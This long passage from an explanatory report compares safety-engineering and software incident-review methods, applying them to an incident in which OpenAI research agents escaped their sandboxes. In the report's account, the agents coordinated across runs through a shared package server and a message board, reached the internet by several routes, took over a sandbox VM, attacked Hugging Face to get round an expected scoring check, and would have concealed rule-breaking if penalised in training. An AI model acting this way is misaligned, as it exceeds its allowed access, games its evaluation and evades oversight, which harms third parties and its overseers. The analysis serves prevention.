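Ordinary software first picks out the unusual signals and events, and a language model condenses them into one timeline for all the analysts. In an earlier version, each analyst searched the recording separately, which cost more than twice as much. After receiving the timeline, the analysts work independently, using different methods, and each must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. The system then merges matching explanations and ranks them, giving extra weight to those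 that several analysts reached independently.

Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents for which engineers had already found a fix. The faulty file appeared among its top three explanations in 10 cases, compared with eight for a single agent using the same model and tools. The full system located the fault more precisely in four cases and less precisely in two, and the other six were ties. These results are weak evidence that the extra analysts help, because a split at least as favourable as four to two would happen by chance about a third of the time if the two approaches were equally good. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the full system and $0.94 for the single agent.

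Individual cases are a better argument for separating out the reporter's theory. In one case, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the reporter blamed its speed control. The single agent followed this theory and missed the fault. In the full system, an analyst that hadn't seen the theory found the real cause, a terrain check that switched off above a certain speed, but the system ranked it only third because no other analyst had found it. In another case, only the analyst assigned to the reporter's theory found the right explanation, so discarding the theory would also have been a mistake.

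Finding the faulty code was easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers judged the same explanations against the known fixes. One accepted at least one explanation in nine of the 12 cases, and the other in only four. In three cases the system identified a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of the failure. Both engineers found the timelines helpful for narrowing the search in eight cases, including two where they had rejected every explanation.

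Volvo's engineers could compare the answers with a known fix, and the trucks' software had no incentive to tamper with the recording. Wijk and colleagues had neither advantage, but Volvo's way of handling theories might still help with agent transcripts. An agent's chain of thought contains its own justification for its actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have accepted such justifications too easily. Investigators could give most of their AI analysts only the agent's actions and the results, and have one analyst test the agent's reasoning against them.

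## How safety engineering looks for causes

Once investigators have a timeline, they have to work out why the events happened. Safety engineers have several methods for this, which differ mainly in how much the investigator examines. The simplest follows one chain of events backwards, and the most thorough examines everyone who could have prevented the harm, up to the company's leaders.

### Five whys

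The five whys method comes from Toyota's factories. The investigator asks why a failure happened, then why that cause occurred, and so on, about five times. Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota engineer who made the method famous, gave the example of a machine that stopped because an overload had blown its fuse. The overload came from a bearing without enough oil. The bearing lacked oil because the pump worked badly, the pump worked badly because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because there was no filter to keep metal scraps out. Adding a filter fixes the problem, since a new fuse alone would soon have blown too.

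The method takes minutes, needs little training and ends with a single root cause. But the root depends on who is asking. Two analysts might investigate the outage of 4 July, when OpenAI's agents knocked out the shared package server, as follows:

| Step | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did the server go down? Agents overloaded it. | Why did the server go down? Agents overloaded it. |
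| 2 | Why were they so active on it? They were exchanging messages and running their own code. | Why were they still active on 4 July? The test was still running. |
| 3 | Why could they run their own code? They had administrator access. | Why was the test still running? On 27 June, on-call staff had advised that it did not have to stop. |
| 4 | Why did they have that access? An old login feature had a flaw. | Why did the staff advise that? Perhaps no rule treated messages between separate runs as a reason to stop. |
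| 5 | Why was the flaw still there? Nobody had known about it. | Why was there no such rule? Perhaps nobody expected separate runs to cooperate. |
| Root cause | A software flaw | A missing rule |

The second analyst has to guess the last two answers, because OpenAI has not explained the advice. Otherwise both chains agree with the company's technical report. The first analyst would fix the flaw. OpenAI did this, and agents later got back online by another route. The second would write a rule for stopping tests and leave the flaw unfixed. A third analyst might ask why the agents sought help and identify the impossible tasks as the cause.

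The chains diverge at the second question because the outage had several causes, and the method keeps only one answer to each question. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, calls the search for a single cause "root cause seduction". According to the slides, this search gives investigators an illusion of control and leads them to fix symptoms while the same accident keeps happening. Investigators can partly avoid this problem by writing down every answer to each question, which turns the chain into a tree.

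### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works down through all the conditions that could produce it. These conditions are joined by OR gates, where any one of them is enough to produce the event above, or by AND gates, where all of them must be present.

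Take as the top event an agent on an offline task reaching the internet. In a simplified tree, this happens if the block on direct connections fails (D). It also happens if agents can reach the package server (R), the server can reach the internet (I), and the server has a flaw that lets agents send requests through it. Let F1 stand for the flaws that OpenAI closed during the rebuild and F2 for the one that agents used afterwards. Then

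internet access = D OR (R AND I AND (F1 OR F2)).

The analyst uses the tree to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of conditions that can cause the top event. This tree has three: {D}, {R, I, F1} and {R, I, F2}.

The rebuild removed F1, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But the combination {R, I, F2} remained. If OpenAI had instead cut the server off from the internet, it would have removed I, which would have eliminated both combinations and any others that depended on undiscovered flaws. Agents could still have installed packages the server already held. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the agents' access to the server, and it later removed the server from their environment.

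Fault trees can also show how likely the top event is, provided the analyst knows which failures are independent. Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both at once. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, which leaves each barrier a 0.009 chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance that both fail is then about

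0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or roughly 1 in 900. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and here it makes the protection about eleven times weaker than it looks. Adding a third barrier with the same shared weakness hardly helps, since the risk only falls to about 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth does much more, bringing the risk down to about 1 in 5,000 with just two barriers.

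OpenAI's protections had this problem. A diagram would show the sandbox, the network controls and the separation between runs as three barriers, but an agent could get around all of them through the package server. On 9 July, for example, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to go online. OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through the package server instead. OpenAI has since concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

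*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives an example from an older industry, the chemical plant disaster at Bhopal. The plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and some, including the refrigeration, had been switched off.

The 1% figures are only an illustration, and nobody could estimate real ones for OpenAI's sandboxes, because software flaws don't occur at random the way valve failures do. A flaw is either there or not, and agents search for flaws and tell one another what they find. Fault trees also tend to direct attention to broken parts, but the first message board didn't require a broken part because the agents' ordinary login was enough. An analyst could add this use of the login to the tree, but would have to think of it first.

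### Layered defences and AcciMap

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator pressing the wrong button. Others are latent conditions, which managers and designers create long before the accident. The login that many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared was a latent condition that did no harm until an agent left a note. Investigators using the model list the defences and look for holes in each, and the aviation scheme HFACS turns this into a checklist.

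The picture is easy to remember, which may be its main strength. But it suggests that the holes line up by chance, whereas OpenAI's agents went looking for them. It also doesn't show how the holes got there or whether one decision caused several of them.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed AcciMap in the 1990s to show how decisions at different levels combine. The investigator draws a row for each level, from government at the top through regulators, company management and operational staff to equipment at the bottom. The investigator then places contributing events and decisions in these rows and draws arrows from causes to effects. In an AcciMap of the July outage, the shared login would go in the bottom row and the on-call staff's advice a little higher. The rows for company management and regulators would be nearly empty, because little about them is public.

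An AcciMap fits on one page and makes such gaps obvious. However, the method gives little guidance on what to include or how to test a causal link, so two careful investigators can draw quite different maps. An AcciMap also shows which decisions mattered but not why people made them.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's work. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sets out STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that treats safety as a matter of control. A safe system stays within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a tank, and an accident happens when the people and machines responsible fail to enforce them.

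Each controller, whether a person, a team or a program, gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses commands based on its process model, which is its representation of the system's state. If that model is wrong, a controller can cause harm even when it is working properly. For instance, a thermostat mounted above a radiator will turn the heating off while the room is still cold. The control structure consists of the people, rules and machines that constrain a process, and the commands and feedback between them.

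CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the matching investigation method. The MIT slides demonstrate it with Comair pilot Paul Nelson's analysis of the crash of Comair flight 5191 in August 2006. At Lexington, Kentucky, the crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. An investigator who looked only at the crew's actions would note that they never checked their compass heading against the runway.

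Nelson's analysis records four things about each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs, and the context. The crew believed they were on the right runway. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their chart did not show the change. A dark runway did not alarm them because they thought lights were out all over the airport. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the changes, but Comair's procedures left it out of the flight papers. In the tower, one tired air traffic controller was doing two jobs. The facility's requests for more staff had been unsuccessful, and its managers interpreted the verbal instruction to have two controllers on duty as only a preference. The analysis continues up through the chart publisher to the national aviation regulator.

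### Drawing OpenAI's control structure

Leveson's book describes nine steps, which fall into five parts: assembling the facts, drawing the control structure, examining each controller, looking for flaws across the whole structure, and recommending changes. Investigators may move back and forth between them.

Assembling the facts includes deciding what the system should have prevented. In this case the loss is the break-in at Hugging Face, and the hazard is an agent acting on systems outside its test. Two constraints follow. Agents must stay within the systems assigned to them, and if any get out, OpenAI must notice and stop them before they do harm.

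The investigator then draws the control structure that should have enforced these constraints. OpenAI has not published a full account of who was responsible for what, so some of the responsibilities below are inferred from each group's role.

| Controller | Responsibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Solve the task through the specified weakness, inside the sandbox | They contacted other runs, went online and attacked Hugging Face |
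| Sandbox and package server | Supply software while keeping runs offline and apart | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet through the server |
| Evaluation team | Choose tasks and settings, and start and stop runs | The tests ran without the usual safeguards and included impossible tasks |
| On-call staff | Assess alerts and recommend a response | They advised on 27 June that the test did not have to stop |
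| Security leaders | Contain an attack and find out how far it went | They had the server rebuilt without knowing about the message board |
| Company leadership | Set acceptable risks and decide who can stop or restart work | Unknown before 20 July |

Commands pass down this structure, for example when the evaluation team launches a run. Feedback should pass back up through transcripts, alerts and reports. A complete analysis would also include organisations outside OpenAI, including Hugging Face, the creators of ExploitGym, and JFrog, whose software had the flaws.

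### Why each action seemed right at the time

After an accident, the safer choice looks obvious because everyone knows the outcome. To counter this hindsight bias, Leveson tells investigators to assume that most people meant well and to find out why their actions made sense to them at the time. Listing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did.

Investigators can ask what an agent believed, even though they can't assume it had good intentions. In this case, the agents expected the automated scorer to reject flags obtained by the wrong route, but as far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never built that check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags and could have submitted them. Much of what they did over the following days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around the check they expected.

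Correcting that belief would still have been a poor remedy, because the agents would then have cheated successfully, perhaps without anyone noticing. Mistaken beliefs also don't explain why agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and CAST offers little help with that question.

OpenAI had agents download software from an internal package server partly for safety, so that their sandboxes would not have to contact public sites directly. But Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory, the software running on the server, is not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see what other runs were installing even before any of them left a message. The server was working normally, but OpenAI was also relying on it to isolate runs from each other, which it could not do. It is not public whether anyone had checked this beforehand.

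The evaluation team ran the tests without the usual safeguards and let some agents reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. Both choices are reasonable in a test of the models' maximum capabilities, if the sandbox holds. The public record doesn't show whether the team knew when the July runs started that agents had taken over the package server in June, or whether it knew how many of the tasks were probably impossible.

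By OpenAI's account, the on-call staff had found the message board and discovered that agents were using the server as a route into the network. Their advice is hard to understand without knowing their reasons. One plausible explanation is that signs of hacking looked normal because ExploitGym is a hacking test. A CAST investigator would ask the people on duty what similar alerts had turned out to be, what the consequences of stopping the test would have been, and whether they had the authority to stop it.

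The security leaders who dealt with the outage seem to have believed that they needed to repair a compromised server. Their response was competent for that problem. OpenAI rebuilt the server, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new runs. The leaders needed to know that agents in separate runs were cooperating, and might do so again, to see that this was not enough. OpenAI says that neither the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to them. It does not say why the findings of 27 June had not reached them.

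Least is known about the role of the company's leadership. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. It says its governance process reviewed the investigation and the fixes. It has not said what either body knew before the attack, who approved resuming the tests on 7 July, what evidence the approvers had, or whether they were under pressure to meet a deadline. OpenAI's planned changes include clarifying who can pause work and who can approve resuming it, which suggests, but does not prove, that this authority was unclear in July.

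As a result, the lower half of the control structure is much better documented than the upper half. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope. The public record of decisions made by people at OpenAI consists only of a few paragraphs written by the company.

### Flaws that cross the structure

Some problems become visible only when an investigator looks at the controllers together. Leveson gives the example of Walkerton, a Canadian town where contaminated water caused an *E. coli* outbreak. The local utility and two government ministries shared responsibility for following up on inspection reports, and each assumed the others were doing it.

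At OpenAI, too, different people knew about different parts of the problem. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, points out that a researcher reading transcripts could see odd model behaviour, a security system could detect suspicious use of credentials, and an infrastructure operator could see a service failing. Each view suggested a different response. The clearest evidence for this explanation is that OpenAI's responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know about it.

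Leveson also asks how the system changed before the accident, because organisations often drift towards greater risk without noticing. Singh makes a related comparison with the *Challenger* disaster, where the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that repeated decisions to accept technical problems had made further problems seem acceptable. She called this the normalisation of deviance. It may describe the advice of 27 June, but it fits the July restart less well. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responding to the outage did not know about the message board, so they could not have become used to the problem. If this is right, poor communication is the better explanation.

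OpenAI reports that it trained the research model while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access, so a weakness in the environment may have shaped the model that later exploited it. Rebuilding the server would not have reversed any such effect on the model. Restoring the equipment to its original state could therefore still leave the overall system more dangerous than before.

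### Choosing what to change

Each finding should lead to a recommendation. If the package server undermined several barriers, no service that untrusted agents can reach should also be connected to the internet. If responders did not know whether messages between separate runs mattered, any such message should pause the test until a named person has reviewed it. Whoever handled the outage should have had the findings of 27 June, so each new incident file should include earlier files about the same system. Singh adds that OpenAI should record the evidence and reasons for any decision to restart.

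A thorough analysis can easily produce too many recommendations. For a fictional accident at a chemical plant, Leveson lists more than 30, from protecting tanks against rain to setting up a community safety committee. She suggests prioritizing those that would affect the most future accidents, but admits that no algorithm can identify them and that politics will influence the choice.

Leveson's 2026 paper distinguishes three levels of cause that help with this choice. The lowest is the events themselves, which are usually unique to one accident. Above them are conditions such as a badly designed valve or an operator's mistake, which may contribute to several accidents. The highest level is systemic factors such as complacency, production pressure and poor feedback, which can contribute to many accidents across an organisation or industry. Closing a flaw in the package server addresses the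 second level, while deciding who must be told when agents in separate runs start cooperating addresses the third. Every recommendation also needs an owner and a way to check whether it reduced the risk.

### The evidence for CAST

Most of the evidence that CAST works better than older methods comes from people close to it. Leveson's book describes three comparisons:

- Robert Arnold analysed an air traffic incident with both STAMP and SOAM, a method used by Europe's air traffic organisation. He concluded that STAMP led him further into how the parts of the system interacted and changed over time.
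- Nelson compared his Comair analysis with the official report, which he thought had focused too narrowly on causes close to the crash.
- Margaret Stringfellow, one of Leveson's former students, reanalysed the crash of a Predator drone. She found every factor in a published HFACS analysis and others besides, especially at the higher levels of the organisation.

These studies show that CAST can add factors to an existing analysis, but not that those factors were correct or that fixing them would have prevented another accident. An analyst who looks for organisational causes after someone else has finished their analysis will probably find some.

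The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a larger trial with its own staff, described in *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021). The project manager invited more than 60 people to training sessions. In the workshops, groups of two to five applied the method to two real events. The participants noted that most of their findings, including incorrect engineering assumptions and the reasons behind people's errors, were missing from the official reports. Everyone who answered a survey thought the agency would benefit from CAST.

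The trial also gives some idea of the effort the method requires. Participants needed hands-on practice with an experienced facilitator, because reading and lectures were not enough. About a third could not attend every session, and some of them became confused. Even those who attended everything would have needed more training to become skilled investigators. Thomas and colleagues don't report how many hours an analysis took or how long the same staff would have needed with another method.

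Teams of about four or more people produced the most consistent results. This doesn't show that independent teams would agree, because the facilitator reviewed every group's results with all the groups after each step, which would tend to bring their answers closer together. The report gives no numerical measure of agreement. Its lead author, John Thomas, had contributed to the CAST example in Leveson's book.

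A better test would give several teams the same evidence but different methods, have them work separately, and measure how much their findings overlap. It would also need independent judges, who might still disagree, as the two engineers in the Volvo trial did. Leveson herself wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons of the new tools with traditional ones were only beginning.

Researchers have also used CAST far outside chemical plants and aviation. *Cyber Safety* (Van Eikema Hommes, Salim and colleagues, 2015) applies it to the theft of customer data from the retailer TJX, a computer break-in like the one at Hugging Face but with human attackers. A more recent thesis by Braden Brower, in the collection of MIT's systems safety group, PSAS, uses it to study suicide risk and substance abuse among sailors during an aircraft carrier's overhaul.

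Autonomous agents are harder to analyze with systems methods. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of these methods, warns that advanced automation and artificial general intelligence are likely to expose further flaws in them. One difficulty is deciding where to put an agent in the control structure, because it controls its tools while the sandbox and the evaluation team are supposed to control it. During the attack, some agents also directed hundreds of others, forming a control structure that OpenAI had not designed. An investigator who drew only the official structure would miss it.

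### Speed and responsibility

Critics object that systems methods take too long. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests less than three days after the outage, and no team could have interviewed everyone and completed a CAST analysis by then. But the company could have made a better decision without a complete analysis by asking what earlier responders had found on the same server, what other routes to the internet remained, and who had the authority to approve a restart. Asking a short list of questions taken from CAST might have revealed the message board in an afternoon.

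Companies also don't need to investigate every incident in equal depth. The Energy Institute's guide *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) recommends deciding clearly which incidents and near misses warrant investigation. For a failed backup that harms nobody, five whys may be enough, particularly if the investigator writes down more than one answer to each question. An agent crossing a security boundary warrants a deeper investigation, even if it does no damage.

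Another objection is that systems methods spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held accountable. Leveson invites this criticism when she says that "more to blame" is not a relevant concept and that no part of a system is more important than another. A company could use such language to present its managers' decision as one small factor among dozens.

Her answer is that blame makes people hide mistakes and usually falls on those with the least power. The MIT slides leave blame to the courts. An investigator using CAST still establishes who was responsible for what, starting with what each controller was supposed to do, and reports any constraint that nobody had the job of enforcing. In OpenAI's case, the investigator would name the role, if there was one, that had to approve the restart.

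Still, Leveson's claim that no part matters more than another is too strong, because she also tells investigators to rank their recommendations by how many accidents each could prevent. That ranking makes sense only if some parts matter more for prevention. At OpenAI, the managers who could pause every test had far more power to prevent the attack than the engineer on call. Singh likewise argues that a company deploying agents remains responsible for setting and enforcing their limits, even when it could not have predicted exactly what they would do.

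## How software teams review incidents, and how the two traditions compare

Safety engineers developed their methods for accidents that are rare and often fatal. Software outages are far more frequent and usually hurt no one, so software companies needed a review that a team could finish in days and repeat many times a year. Google's version, published in its 2016 handbook, is one of the best known.

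### Google's post-mortem

Google's teams decide in advance which incidents require a post-mortem. Common triggers include data loss, a monitoring failure, a long outage that users notice, a slow repair, and any case where an on-call engineer had to step in, for example to roll back a release. Anyone with a stake in the incident can also request one. A Google engineer's slides from the SRE MUC Meetup (2023) also list near misses, where only luck kept an event from meeting the criteria.

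In a post-mortem, a software team describes the incident and its impact, sets out a timeline and explains the causes. The team then lists fixes, known as action items, and gives each one an owner. At the software conference Conf42 in 2022, the Google engineer Ramón Medrano Llamas showed the company's standard example, an imaginary outage of a Shakespeare search service. The discovery of a new sonnet brings a rush of visitors, and the service goes down for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries. Under "root causes", the example post-mortem lists a combination of exceptionally high load and a resource leak that occurred when searches failed. According to Conf42's summary, Medrano Llamas advised teams to keep asking why until they understand the causes and can act on them.

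Google says that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed," so senior engineers review the draft. They check whether the team saved the important data, looked deeply enough for causes and gave the fixes the right priority. Google then shares the post-mortem widely and keeps it in an archive.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June would probably have qualified as at least a near miss. Even a draft post-mortem shared across the company might have reached the leaders who handled the July outage.

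### Why post-mortems avoid blame

A blameless post-mortem identifies what contributed to an incident without accusing any person or team. The reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the practice to health care and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal.

The main reason for it is that punishment cuts off useful information. An engineer who ran the wrong command knows things that no log records, such as what they expected the command to do. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, describes the effect of punishment in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. When a company punishes one engineer, the others stop volunteering details. Managers then know less about how people do their work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next error becomes more likely. Etsy asked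 engineers for a full account of their mistakes and involved them in designing the fixes, so they still had to answer for what had happened.

Google rewards people for handling their mistakes well. In 2014 an engineer released a change that took down a critical service, then immediately rolled it back. The outage lasted four minutes. Colleagues awarded the engineer two bonuses, and employees applauded at a company-wide meeting.

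The argument that blamelessness prevents incidents is stronger than the evidence for it. Google reports from experience that a blameless culture makes systems more reliable, but it doesn't compare its teams with similar ones that assign blame. Google also has skilled staff and good tools, which could explain much of its reliability.

### The dispute over root causes

Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, made the argument that many software engineers now use against root causes. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998) notes that hospitals, power stations and similar systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault is rarely enough to cause a disaster. These systems always contain hidden flaws, which people work around most of the time. A disaster happens when several flaws combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook concludes that calling one of them the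 root cause is "fundamentally wrong" as a technical explanation and reflects a social need to blame something specific.

Allspaw recommended the paper to people who run websites in Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009). He went through its argument in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), and his readers tested it on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. One reader listed a sequence of events that included bad weather, frozen speed sensors and the autopilot disconnecting. Another replied that the root cause was the pilots' final mistake of holding the nose up in a stall, because they could have recovered by lowering it. Allspaw answered that the pilots must have had a reason for climbing, and that preventing similar accidents depends on finding it. A third reader observed that a disaster can have more than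 one cause even if a single action would have prevented it.

Cook's claim that every contributing factor is necessary does not always hold for agents that look for other routes. OpenAI's agents got back online after the company had closed one flaw, so that flaw had not been necessary. A team therefore can't assume that removing whichever factor is easiest to remove will prevent a repeat.

Cook also argues that the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice, because the hidden flaws keep changing, and that fixes aimed at the last step before an accident mostly add complexity. He is probably right about identical accidents, but OpenAI's agents had a very similar one less than two days after the first.

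The most common objection is that a report without a root cause gives nobody anything to fix. One of Allspaw's readers complained that his advice was abstract and mostly told people what to avoid. The reader's own employers had more basic problems, such as a measurement nobody was watching. A list of fifteen contributing factors can also let every manager assume that someone else will act.

In *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, J. Paul Reed reports that 91% of respondents to an industry survey saw recording fixes as the core purpose of a post-incident review. He then spent three months observing 12 engineers at a company that treated lists of fixes as secondary and concentrated on how its teams understood their systems. The company still found things to fix. In one case, a security engineer had disabled some options in shared networking software, and another team's service later failed when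 it installed the new version. Restoring the options would have been the obvious repair, but the review found the wider problem that the security team didn't know who was using which version. The company began to track this, and the security team began asking teams that still used old versions why they did.

Reed studied how engineers used their reports, not whether incidents became rarer, and he deliberately chose a high-performing company. Still, the case shows that a team can assign a useful fix without agreeing on a root cause, though it needs to make someone responsible for carrying the fix out.

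Engineers also disagree about the term "root cause". In Reed's study, developers used it twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. Google uses the term too, but usually allows for several root causes in one incident, as in the Shakespeare example. Its "root causes" are often what Cook would call contributors.

### Learning from incidents

Cook and Allspaw influenced a school of practice known as learning from incidents. Its best-known manual is *Howie* (short for "how we got here"), by Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who had worked with Jones at Netflix, welcomed it in *The Howie Guide* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) as a practical answer for people who wanted to go beyond root-cause analysis but didn't know how.

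The company first chooses an investigator who understands the system but took no part in the response and has no authority over the people involved. The investigator reads the chat logs, alerts and on-call schedules, marks important moments, and builds a timeline with a list of open questions. The investigator then interviews the people involved to learn what the records leave out, including how they really do the work and where this differs from the written procedure. O'Reilly's *Broken Incentives and Initiatives* recommends asking what someone's thought process was, because "why did you do that?" can sound like an accusation.

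Next, the investigator sends a draft of the findings to the participants so that nothing in the review meeting surprises them. The group discusses fixes in a separate meeting, or at least a separate part of the same one. Reed describes a typical review in which people spend most of an hour on what happened and then rush through the fixes in the last ten minutes. Maguire and colleagues also prefer "blame-aware" to "blameless", because people tend to look for someone to blame and do better to admit it.

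Members of this school distrust average repair times. According to Dark Reading, mean time to repair (MTTR) came from manufacturing, where parts wear out in fairly predictable ways. Software incidents vary much more. InfoQ reports that 53% of incidents in the VOID, a public database of incident reports, ended within two hours, but a few lasted far longer and raised the average. Suppose a company has nine one-hour incidents and one 31-hour incident in a quarter, for an average of four hours. If the next quarter's ten incidents each last two hours, the average falls by half even though the typical incident has become twice as long.

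In *Tales from the VOID*, Nash (2022) drew on nearly 2,000 reports from 660 organisations to argue that MTTR is unreliable. It's also often unclear when an incident started or ended. OpenAI began stopping its tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. By then, the incident had lasted more than eight days if counted from when the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, or more than two months if counted from the first note on the package server.

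### What agents change

A learning review depends on interviews, but investigators can't interview an agent the way they would interview a person. They can give the same model a transcript and ask why it acted as it did, but the answer will be a new interpretation of the transcript, not a memory. Running the task again may also produce different behaviour, so investigators need to check any explanation against the original record.

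The system may also have changed before the review is finished, because developers update models and prompts and give agents new tools and permissions. The team may then apply its findings to a different system. Vanessa Huerta Granda, who co-wrote *Howie*, discussed this problem in her November 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco, *It's Never the Thing That Broke*. The pace of change is also rising. In *AI in SRE*, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe organisations that aim for up to four times their previous productivity with AI coding tools, and warn that manual reviews can't keep up.

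One sensible response is to share early findings within a day or two and complete the full analysis later. Investigators can also prioritize findings that will still apply after the next model update. For example, a rule about who can stop a test would apply to any model the company tested.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, a software entrepreneur, to have agents respond to outages first and call a human only when they get stuck. Hochstein thinks this will often work, but he fears that agents will one day face a problem they can't solve and make it worse before any human gets involved. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault and the agents' attempted repairs at the same time, possibly while the agents were still making changes. A post-mortem of such an incident would need to separate the damage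 caused by the original fault from the damage caused by the attempted repairs. Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but Malesevic and Heiser report in *AI in SRE* that Google already uses agents in its operations.

Hochstein adds that nobody knows how people will judge the agents' part in such an incident. The Hugging Face attack already raises this question, because many of the agents recognised that they were acting outside their assigned tasks. Even people usually get only limited protection. European aviation law, for example, protects honest mistakes but not gross negligence or wilful violations.

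Much of the case for blamelessness doesn't apply to agents. Engineers may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, whereas a developer can record an agent's actions whether or not the agent cooperates. Investigators can therefore write plainly that an agent knew a rule and broke it. But if developers penalise a model in training whenever its chain of thought admits to breaking a rule, the model may learn to leave out the admission and keep breaking the rule.

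Allspaw lists the traditional responses to human error, which are to fire the person, keep them away from anything dangerous, or retrain them. He objects that these leave the surrounding conditions unchanged. Such responses can do more good with an agent than with a person, because withdrawing or retraining a model affects every copy of it. OpenAI did withdraw its research model, but people had also chosen the test's settings, given the sandboxes a shared login and let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Their decisions still need a blameless review, since the reasons for the advice to let it continue are among the most important facts missing from the public record.

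### The methods compared

The table below compares the two forms of software review with CAST, which represents safety engineering and examines everyone who had a part in keeping a system safe.

| | Google-style post-mortem | Learning-from-incidents review | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One incident, usually in one service | How people understood and handled the incident | The whole control structure, up to managers and regulators |
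| When inquiry stops | When the team understands the causes well enough to act | When more interviews are no longer worth the time | When investigators have examined each controller and the links between them |
| Treatment of people | Assumes good intentions and accuses nobody | Treats them as experts on their own work | Establishes each person's responsibilities and beliefs, and leaves blame to the courts |
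| Time and cost | Low: often a one-hour meeting, plus writing and review | Medium: a trained investigator and several interviews | High: a trained team and an experienced facilitator |
| Typical output | A timeline, causes, and fixes with owners | An account of how the incident came about, with fixes decided separately | Recommendations for every level of the organisation |
| Fit with agents | Fast enough for systems that change often, but may fix only the route one agent took | Good at explaining staff decisions, but agents can't be interviewed reliably | Can explain failures where nothing broke, but may miss structures that agents create themselves |

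The amount of work each method typically takes can vary. Maguire and colleagues encourage teams to do more or less depending on the incident, and a team can do just part of a CAST analysis. Companies can also combine the methods, for instance by writing a quick post-mortem of every incident and reserving CAST for the most serious.

### Google's use of STAMP

Google has gone further than most software companies in combining the two traditions. The company's handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), introduces the subject with a 2019 outage in which people mostly couldn't find places in Japan on Google Maps. Google's engineers wrote a thorough post-mortem, but the editors use the case to argue for anticipating incidents as well as fixing what broke.

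In an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss explain why Google adopted STAMP, Leveson's theory of safety as a control problem. Google had long given each service an error budget, the amount of failure it could tolerate in return for releasing new features quickly, but no privacy breaches or data loss are acceptable. Post-mortems also help less in preventing kinds of failure that have never happened. Google now uses CAST to investigate past incidents and a related method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for possible future ones.

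In STPA, engineers decide which losses they must prevent and draw the control structure. They then list the commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances and work out how each could happen. For example, Google had a program that reduced a service's computing quota if the service seemed not to need it. In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service and scheduled a large cut. A safety feature delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but no one was notified. The cut went ahead and caused a major outage.

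Falzone and Treynor Sloss say the system was in a hazard state for those weeks, meaning it could have caused a loss at any time if conditions turned bad. Engineers who look for hazard states have much longer to act than those who wait for a failure. OpenAI's shared server was in a similar state by 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file there, almost three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

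Google has published one direct comparison of the old and new methods, *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025), which applies both to the same Google Maps incident. The company had imported US census data that gave cities the wrong names in six states. Ordinary root-cause analysis attributed the errors to inadequate checking tools and a poor choice of states for the sample that staff had checked. A random sample of five of the 50 states would have missed all six faulty ones about half the time, and reviewers would have needed to sample 19 states to bring that chance below 5%.

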